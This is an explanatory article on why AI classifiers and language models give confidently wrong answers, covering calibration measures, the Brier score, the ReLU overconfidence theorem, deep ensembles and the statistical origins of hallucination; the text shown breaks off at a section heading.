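# Confident errors by AI models: why they happen and how to explain them to users and designers

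## What it means for a model to be confident and wrong

A confident error is a wrong answer that an AI model gives with a high confidence score, a high stated confidence or unhedged wording, so the person who receives it gets no cue to check it. Most examples come from classifiers and language models. A classifier sorts an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into one of a fixed list of categories. One built to read handwritten digits may label a picture of a shoe as a digit with a score close to 1. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text. It may present an invented date or court case as fact, an error that researchers call hallucination.

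Much of the vocabulary for studying such errors comes from weather forecasting, where people compared stated probabilities with the actual weather long before computers made the forecasts. Applying it to AI models takes some care, partly because a model's answer can come with several numbers instead of the single one in a rain forecast.

### Three things called confidence

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model computes for its chosen answer. A classifier first computes a raw number for every category. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw numbers of 5, 2 and 1 become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the model picks the first category with a score of 0.94. The scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1 (apart from rounding), but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee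 that answers with a score of 0.94 are right 94% of the time.

A language model also computes probabilities, but for tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. To measure confidence on multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. In a free-text answer, no single token expresses the whole claim, and they found that the average token probability reflects fluency more than correctness. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often it gives the most common answer. Few users see any of these measures. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek let developers retrieve token probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely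 tokens at each step.

Stated confidence is what a language model reports when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. Evidence suggests that it is not a readout of the computed score. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 openly available models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared the ratings with the computed scores. Averaged over whole tasks, the two had a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Question by question, the average correlation was only 0.135, so a high rating on one answer is weak evidence of a high computed score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the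 token probabilities could explain, so stated confidence seems to draw on additional information. Even so, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, concludes that scores derived from token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

The tone of the text is another sign of confidence, and the one most people go by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give a made-up example in which the model's computed score for its answer is 0.46, but a person who reads its fluent explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. Hedges, the words and phrases that signal doubt, could in principle close such a gap, but in the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained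 none. The hedges that did appear carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

Phrases that express confidence also don't correspond to fixed percentages. Terranova and colleagues asked about ten native speakers of each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might express, and for English the average range was 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers interpreted the most confident phrases as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did. So when a model is reported to be "95% confident", readers can't tell which of three quantities somebody measured, and the three can differ for the same answer.

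### Calibration

Suppose a model attaches 90% to an answer and the answer is wrong. That alone does not show that 90% was the wrong number. A model whose 90% answers are right exactly nine times in ten gets the tenth one wrong, and in a run of ten such answers the chance of at least one error is about 65%. A hundred answers are more telling: ten errors would be just what the number implies, and twenty-five would be very hard to put down to luck. (The exception is a confidence of exactly 100%, which a single error refutes.)

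The property at stake is calibration, the match between confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made the subject prominent in modern machine learning, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

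Calibration is a property of groups of answers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters can therefore give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30% for tomorrow. If the first groups days by air pressure and the second by month, tomorrow belongs to a different group in each scheme, and it may well rain on 60% of the days in one group and 30% of those in the other. Nobody can check which number is the true probability for tomorrow, because tomorrow happens only once. Slides from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML extend the point to patients, no two of whom have exactly the same medical history. A single confident error can be harmful, and its cause may be worth tracing, but judging whether the confidence was too high requires many answers.

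Engineers usually examine a model's answers with a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it mean the model is right more often.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 60 answers at 95% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. Of the first group, 48 are right, so its accuracy is 80%, 15 points below the stated confidence. Of the second group, 24 are right, so its accuracy is 60% and matches the stated confidence. The first group contains twelve errors, when 95% accuracy would mean only three. Calibrating the model would lower its stated confidence in that group to 80%, but would not correct any of the twelve errors.

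Since a diagram is awkward to compare across models, researchers boil it down to the expected calibration error, or ECE. They take the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − confidence of bin|

For the model above, this gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The weighting matters because a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues note. A large gap may come from only a few answers.

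Overconfidence is a related but simpler measure, average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is also 0.09, since the average confidence is 81% and 72 of the 100 answers are right. The two measures differ when a model is too sure on some kinds of question and too doubtful on others, because these errors offset each other in overconfidence but add up in the ECE. If 33 of the 40 answers at 60% confidence had been right, accuracy would have been 81% and overconfidence zero, but the ECE would have doubled to 0.18.

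ECE can also change sharply when a model's confidence barely changes. In an example based on one by Gopalan and Hu, a model gives two answers at 50% confidence, one right and one wrong, and its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 50.1% on the right answer and falls to 49.9% on the wrong one, and each confidence level counts as its own group, the ECE jumps to 0.499, even though the model is, if anything, slightly better. Grouping answers into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ten equal bins have an edge at exactly 50% and separate the two answers, while fifteen keep them together, so the same model's ECE can be 0.499 or 0 depending on the number of bins.

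### Why a calibrated model can still be useless for catching errors

A more basic limit is that calibration alone does not help anyone find the wrong answers. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an essay from the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of an image classifier that is right on half of its images and reports 50% confidence for every one. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help a user decide which images to check because it is the same for all of them. A different model might report 80% confidence for half of the images and be right on 80% of those, and report 20% for the other half and be right on 20%. This model is equally well calibrated, and a user who keeps only the answers above 50% gets a set that is 80% correct.

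Unlike the first model, the second has discrimination, which means its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the wording of answers had an AUROC of 0.56 when treated as a confidence signal.

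The essay also describes a weaker calibrated model, which gives confidences of 60% and 40%, and an overconfident model. The overconfident model gives 90% for the half of its images on which it is right 80% of the time, and 70% for the half on which it is right only 20% of the time. The table lists the measures for all four models, including the Brier score, which the last part of this section discusses. Each model is right on half of its images.

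| Confidence on each half of the images | Accuracy on each half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The last two rows have the same AUROC because the answers are in the same order, and discrimination depends only on order. With a cut-off at 80%, the overconfident model picks out the same good half of the answers. But a user who wanted 80% accuracy and took the confidence scores literally would see an average of 80%, accept every answer, and be right half the time. Finding the proper cut-off takes a set of test cases with known answers.

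Nearly constant confidence occurs in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. On clean images, one model stated nearly the same high confidence every time, and its ECE was low because it was nearly always right. The reliability diagrams for its stated confidence and its computed score looked the same, but the computed score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for the stated confidence. At one low-light setting, the ECE of the stated confidence rose to 0.65, as expected when accuracy changes and confidence hardly does. The computed score's ECE there was 0.61, so detecting errors well on clean images did not ensure good calibration in low light.

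### What calibration is good for

Calibration is still useful. According to the ICLR Blogposts essay, its main use is to estimate a model's average performance without knowing the right answers. If a calibrated model gives 60% confidence for half of a new batch of images and 40% for the rest, its owner can expect about half of the answers to be right without checking any, and can decide that the model is not accurate enough to use.

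Calibration also lets people set a rule in advance. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 0.9 to getting wet. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the person can apply that rule directly to the stated probability, even if a better forecaster could have given a more informative one for that day.

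A calibration guarantee holds only on average, across cases like those used to check it. A medical model can be calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated for a small group with an unusual history, as Gopalan and Hu warn. A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, an interactive explainer from 2022, shows this happening to a rain model when the climate turns drier and the model's scores stay the same.

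The ICLR Blogposts essay argues that research papers justify calibration with tasks that require something else. Its main example is the introduction to the paper by Guo and colleagues, which describes a self-driving car that should rely on other sensors when its detection network is unsure, and a diagnosis network that should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both are decisions about individual cases, and their success depends on discrimination. A calibrated diagnosis network that gave 50% for every patient would send either all of them or none of them to the doctor. The essay finds the same problem in later papers. One of them motivates calibration with a dark-skinned patient who has a 40% risk of cancer and to whom a model assigns 98% confidence of being healthy. A model that is calibrated on average can still produce this terrible outcome.

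Some of the confusion comes from the word "overconfident", which in everyday speech describes a person's attitude on a particular occasion but in this literature refers to an average over many predictions. A reader who learns that neural networks are overconfident can easily conclude that the networks fail to flag their own mistakes, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

The criticism seems right, with one qualification that the essay itself makes. If a hospital has no labelled cases to test on and decides that a doctor must see every patient for whom the model's confidence is below 90%, calibration matters, because the hospital is relying on predictions made with 90% confidence to be right about 90% of the time. The example from Guo and colleagues therefore needs both calibration and confidence that separates right predictions from wrong ones. Some newer papers measure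 the two separately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC as well as ECE because a model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, would have an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

A single measure that responds to both properties has existed since 1950, when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. For each answer, take the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A right answer at 95% costs 0.0025. A wrong one costs 0.9025, more than three and a half times the 0.25 that a wrong answer at 50% would have cost. (The formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squares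 for rain and for no rain, so its scale runs from 0 to 2.)

To see why the score rewards both properties, take a group of answers that all have confidence c and of which a share q are right. Their average cost is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero only when c equals q, so exaggerating confidence makes the score worse. Brier remarked that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". The second term does not depend on c. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers in the group are right, and it shrinks towards zero as the group becomes nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A model keeps this term small by sorting its answers into such nearly uniform groups, an ability called discrimination.

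Meteorologists usually split the Brier score into three parts, following a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, by Siegert, gives it as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the different groups departs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on that overall accuracy. For the model with 60 answers at 95% and 40 at 60%, reliability is 0.0135, resolution is 0.0096 and uncertainty is 0.2016, which gives a Brier score of 0.2055. Giving every answer a confidence of 72% would have scored 0.2016. By this measure the model's confidence is slightly worse than no information, because it loses more by overrating the first group than it gains by separating the two.

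Measuring resolution separately can reveal differences that ECE misses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence, an internal signal and the agreement among repeated answers. The ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which are too close to rank, and the pooled figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. Agreement among repeated answers scored more than twice as high on resolution as stated confidence did.

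The total Brier score can also mislead on its own. In the table above, the overconfident model has the worst score of the four, but it is a much better starting point than the model that gives 50% for everything. Zhu and Ebert, who write about weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability afterward but cannot improve resolution. Relabeling the overconfident model's 90% as 80% and its 70% as 20% lowers its score from 0.29 to 0.16. Relabeling cannot give the 50% model any resolution, because that model assigns the same confidence to every answer.

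## Why classifiers give high scores to inputs they have never seen

The measures above rely on every input having a right answer among the model's categories, but a classifier in use also receives inputs that have none. Google PAIR's 2023 interactive article *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* gives the example of a digit classifier that labels a shoe "2" with 100% confidence. The shoe is an out-of-distribution input for this classifier, meaning that it is unlike the training data.

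### From raw outputs to a score of 100%

The digit classifier has ten outputs, one per digit, and no output for "not a digit". Whatever the image, softmax turns the ten raw outputs into confidence scores. In symbols, with raw outputs z₁ to z_K for K classes,

score of class k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

The scores must add up to 1, so the classifier divides all of the confidence among the ten digits even when the image shows none of them.

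With only three classes and raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the top score is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67. Multiplying the raw outputs by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top score to 0.99. Softmax uses only the differences between raw outputs, not their overall level, so −98, −99 and −100 also give a top score of 0.67. Even if a shoe produced very low raw outputs for every digit, softmax would remove that warning from the scores.

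The arithmetic gives a shoe a score near 1 only if one raw output is far above the rest. Ten equal outputs would give each digit 0.1. A shoe can produce one high output because training rewards features that separate the digits from one another, and a shoe may share some of those features. A flat stroke along the bottom, for example, helps to separate a 2 from a 7, and the sole of a shoe may look like such a stroke. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a classifier for cats and dogs. It may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence if the picture contains features that happen to separate cats from dogs.

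In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required features that tell the two apart. A detector that measured how far each picture's features lay from those of the training pictures had an AUROC of 0.537 for spotting the dogs, barely better than chance.

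A score of 100% for a shoe is an extreme case. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf trained a network on handwritten digits and measured its average top score on several kinds of image. The last column of the table uses a cut-off that 95% of real digits pass.

| Images given to the digit network | Average top score | Share that pass the cut-off |
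|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.991 | 95% |
| Letters | 0.821 | 37% |
| Clothing, including shoes | 0.654 | 12% |
| Gray photographs | 0.492 | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 0.463 | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 100% |

Letters look most like digits and score highest, so resemblance to the training data seems to matter more here than strangeness. The altered noise in the last row shows that someone who searches can still find an image that has no visible digit but gets the maximum score.

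Digits are an easy case. The same team also trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It gave pictures of house numbers an average score of 0.80, and 78% of them passed the equivalent cut-off. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, over 60% of the out-of-distribution images passed.

Li and colleagues explain that the scores indicate which of the classifier's listed classes fits an input best, but the user needs to know whether any of them fits. A familiar photograph can get a low top score if it shows several listed objects, because more than one label fits. The scores separated such photographs from pictures of unlisted objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence, whether high or low, is therefore a poor sign of whether an input is familiar.

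Adding an eleventh output for "anything else" solves the problem if the developers can guess what "anything else" will contain. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### The ReLU theorem

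Hein and colleagues proved that for a very common type of network, confidence rises once an input is different enough from the training data.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within one region, every raw output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

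z_k = v_k · x + a_k,

where x is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), v_k is the list of weights for class k, and a_k is a constant. Convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual pooling steps all preserve this structure, so the theorem covers many image classifiers.

The theorem assumes that in no region do two classes have exactly the same weights. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

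score of class k at αx → 1 as α → ∞.

For almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α will reach any chosen score below 1, such as 0.999. The exceptions are inputs on which two classes tie, and they form a set with zero volume.

The proof needs only a little geometry. As α grows, the point αx moves along a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on each raw output is a straight-line function of α with slope v_k · x. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one output pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on such leads:

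top score = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes).

As the leads grow, the sum approaches zero and the score approaches 1. If the slopes are 2, 1 and 0 and the constants are zero, the top score rises from 0.67 at α = 1 to 0.99 at α = 5. Moving along the ray from α = 1 to α = 5 has the same effect as the earlier multiplication by five.

Hein and colleagues consider the assumption about the weights very mild, because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it. The result also holds with temperature scaling, a correction that divides every raw output by the same constant. The leads are smaller but still grow without limit.

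In practice, the more important condition is that α can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as the researchers who proved it acknowledge. They therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network's top score reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for three others. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the allowed range. After the researchers forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still scored above 95%.

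Valid images with unjustified high scores exist and are easy to make, but they are harsh patterns of noise. Multiplying the pixel values in an image of a digit doesn't produce an image of a shoe. The theorem therefore removes a reason to expect a low score for the shoe, but it doesn't predict what the score will be.

Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. Each raw output in these networks depends on how close the input is to the training examples. Far from all of them, every output approaches zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same score, about 0.1 each for ten digits. Hein and colleagues also proved this, which shows that high confidence far from the data depends on the classifier's architecture.

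They also trained the digit network to give every digit the same score when the input was noise, including noise altered to provoke high scores. The average top score on images of clothing fell from 0.654 to 0.239, while the error rate on digits rose only from 0.51% to 0.66%. The score on images of letters fell much less, from 0.821 to 0.752. The theorem still applied to the retrained network, but the median factor by which an input had to be multiplied for its top score to reach 99.9% was about 3 × 10¹⁵.

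### How training inflates scores on familiar data

A network can also be overconfident about ordinary digits or photographs of the kind it was trained to sort. This overconfidence comes instead from the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

That quantity is usually log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the network's score for the right class. If the network's raw outputs for a training image are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is right, the loss is 0.41. Multiplying the outputs by five reduces the loss to 0.007, even though the network had already picked the right class. As Guo and colleagues point out, a network that classifies almost all of its training images correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

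The same change makes the scores less accurate on new images. Suppose the network gives these raw outputs on every new image, is right on three out of four, and ranks the right class second on the rest. Multiplying the outputs by five raises the average log loss from 0.66 to 1.26. The network's score for its chosen class rises from 0.67 to 0.99, but it is still right 75% of the time. On average over all possible data, the true probabilities minimize log loss, but training minimizes it on a limited set of examples that the network can fit almost perfectly, which leads to overconfident scores on new images.

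Guo and colleagues looked for this effect in networks that were current at the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 5-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.165 for a 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the gap was much narrower, at 0.030 against 0.046. The team then varied one factor at a time. Making a network deeper or wider raised its ECE even when it reduced the number of errors. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration and continued to do so well past the point of best accuracy. This fits the explanation above, since large weights make raw outputs large.

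The most direct evidence comes from the training of a single 110-layer network. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who kept the most accurate version would have kept an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality" for the factors they varied, and they leave open why these changes improve accuracy while damaging calibration.

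### Newer networks

The trend continued only in part. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but they were usually better calibrated on corrupted or otherwise altered images.

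These results support part of the older account. Networks that trained for longer were more accurate but worse calibrated, as the log-loss explanation predicts. The amount of training data made little difference. One network's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the difference between families.

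*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of them with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Comparing ECE alone would rank ConvNeXt as the worse model and would not show that its scores were too low.

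On newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. When data differ from the training data, confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy. This adds to the older networks' existing overconfidence but cancels some of the newer networks' underconfidence. The newer networks improved partly because these two errors happened to offset each other, so the improvement offers little assurance about their calibration on other data.

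The medical tests support this. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On these images, convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the other designs. When the team corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every design. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar images and not from architecture, which is hard to reconcile with Minderer and colleagues' suspicion. Neither team ran the experiments that would separate the effects of training data and architecture.

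All of the altered test sets contained familiar categories under unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog, for which a right answer still exists. These results therefore don't show progress on inputs like the shoe, which fits none of the categories. Li and colleagues did test objects outside the categories, and found that larger networks with more training data detected them better. Even so, for the largest network they tried, any method that uses its internal features would fall more than 5% short of the possible detection performance, as measured by AUROC.

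### Averaging several networks

If training leaves the score of a shoe largely to chance, training again with different random starting weights may produce a different answer. A deep ensemble uses this idea. It is a group of networks that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. The ensemble's score for each class is the average of its members' scores.

Suppose five digit classifiers are given an image of a shoe, and each gives one digit a score of 0.99. Two choose "2", two choose "5" and one chooses "8". The average score for "2" is (2 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.001) ÷ 5, or about 0.40, and the average for "5" is the same. On a clear handwritten 7, all five give "7" a score of 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. The ensemble's top score is therefore much lower for the shoe than for the 7, even though each network is still overconfident about the shoe.

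Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested this on real unseen classes. They trained some networks on digits and showed them letters, and trained others on dogs and showed them ImageNet photographs of everything else. In both experiments, adding networks to the ensemble made the averaged scores less certain. It also improved accuracy on familiar images, reducing the ImageNet error rate from 22.2% with one network to 18.7% with ten.

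The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. In the letter experiment, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. If five networks each give 99% confidence that an I is a 1, the average is also 99%. New random weights do not remove the resemblance between the images, correct a wrong label in the shared training data, or supply a feature that the training task never required. Because the networks have so much in common, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent classifiers.

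*Know Your Limits* (2020) extended the ReLU theorem and showed, under some further assumptions, that the usual uncertainty measures of an ensemble settle at fixed values far from the training data instead of continuing to grow. In the example, the average score might settle at 0.4 if the members favor different digits, or at 1 if they all favor the same one.

A more general objection is that one larger network may do just as well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

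ensemble uncertainty = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of one member.

Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared scores. For the five networks and the shoe, this gives 0.65, of which 0.63 comes from disagreement between the networks and 0.02 from the networks' individual uncertainty. If real ensembles behaved like this example, their networks should disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when the individual networks are equally unsure of both. Abe and colleagues checked 13 ensembles of five networks and found almost no such difference. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images overall, but only because each network was less sure of them.

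They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a new test set. They conclude that disagreement within an ensemble mostly indicates where a bigger network would do better.

This is strong evidence about familiar categories in new photographs. It does not settle the case of the shoe, because the study's unfamiliar test sets contained the same categories as the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did test unseen categories, but they did not compare their ensembles with one larger network. Settling the question for shoes would require comparing a large network with an equally accurate ensemble on objects outside the list, and neither paper does this. Abe and colleagues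 still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, since training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

Making ensemble members disagree more is not a promising solution. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained about 600 ensembles with rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, largely because it disturbed predictions that were confident and correct. The best ensembles had strong members that disagreed little.

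Disagreement may also shrink as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) built ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles, and found that larger members disagreed less and that their disagreement was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Even networks trained on digits disagreed less as they got wider. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited training data, every member would converge on the same function and disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs such as shoes would still exist.

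### Estimating the risk in a particular system

Someone who runs a classifier cannot use any of these arguments to estimate how often it will make confident errors. The ReLU theorem guarantees that inputs with unjustified high scores exist, but users may never submit one. The log-loss argument explains how training can cause overconfidence, but a modern training recipe can leave a network underconfident, as ConvNeXt shows. An ensemble may help with one kind of strange input and fail on another, as the example of the letter I shows. A deployed system may also have safeguards, such as a separate check that rejects images without a digit.

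The share of accepted images that show objects outside a classifier's categories depends heavily on what people send. Suppose the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, roughly as in the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues. If 1% of 1,000 incoming images are unfamiliar, the system accepts about 940 familiar images and 6 unfamiliar ones, so fewer than 1% of the accepted images are unfamiliar. If 20% are unfamiliar, it accepts 760 familiar images and 120 unfamiliar ones, and the share is 14%. The network and its scores are the same in both cases, and the operator can find out which case applies only by sampling the images that users submit.

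## Why language models state guesses as facts

A language model often gives a specific wrong answer even though it can write "I don't know". A digit classifier lacks that option and has to name a digit even when the picture shows a shoe. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

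Kalai also co-wrote the best-known explanation for such answers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The paper argues that learning to predict text produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, and that grading by accuracy then rewards guessing. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The birthday test comes from the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

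Some researchers define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. This excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. Other researchers use the term for any statement that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. If a model states as fact a popular misconception from its training data, that is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

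### Writing valid statements and recognizing them

The first part of the argument is about base models, which have learned only to predict text. False statements in the training text can lead to false output, so Kalai and colleagues assume there are none. They then prove that a base model should still make errors, by linking the task of writing valid statements to that of recognizing them.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so anyone can turn it into a classifier. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible errors. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Its test consists half of valid statements, taken from the same source as the training text, and half of errors picked at random. The theorem is

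error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model and the training source produce statements above the cut-off.

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. If an error is above it, the classifier wrongly accepts the error and the model writes it fairly often. If a valid statement is below it, the classifier wrongly rejects the statement. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the source's text. When δ is zero, 30% of the model's text must also come from below the cut-off. Valid statements there have such low probabilities that together they can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's text, a small part of that 30%, so the rest must be errors.

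If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no reason to prefer any date gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. The classifier's cut-off is 1/364, because 364 of the dates are wrong. Each date's probability is just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the theorem puts the model's minimum error rate at 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

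OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to training an image classifier on pet photographs labeled with each pet's birthday. Even millions of photographs would not help, because nothing in a picture of a dog shows when the dog was born. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, and large base models make few spelling mistakes.

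The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text keeps it small. If a model wrote statements above the cut-off more often than the source does, scaling down those statements' probabilities by a common factor would reduce its log loss. This reasoning applies to the loss averaged over all text from the source, but training uses only a limited sample. Image classifiers became overconfident for this reason, so tests are needed to establish whether a base model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training with reinforcement learning.

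### Estimating errors from facts that appear once

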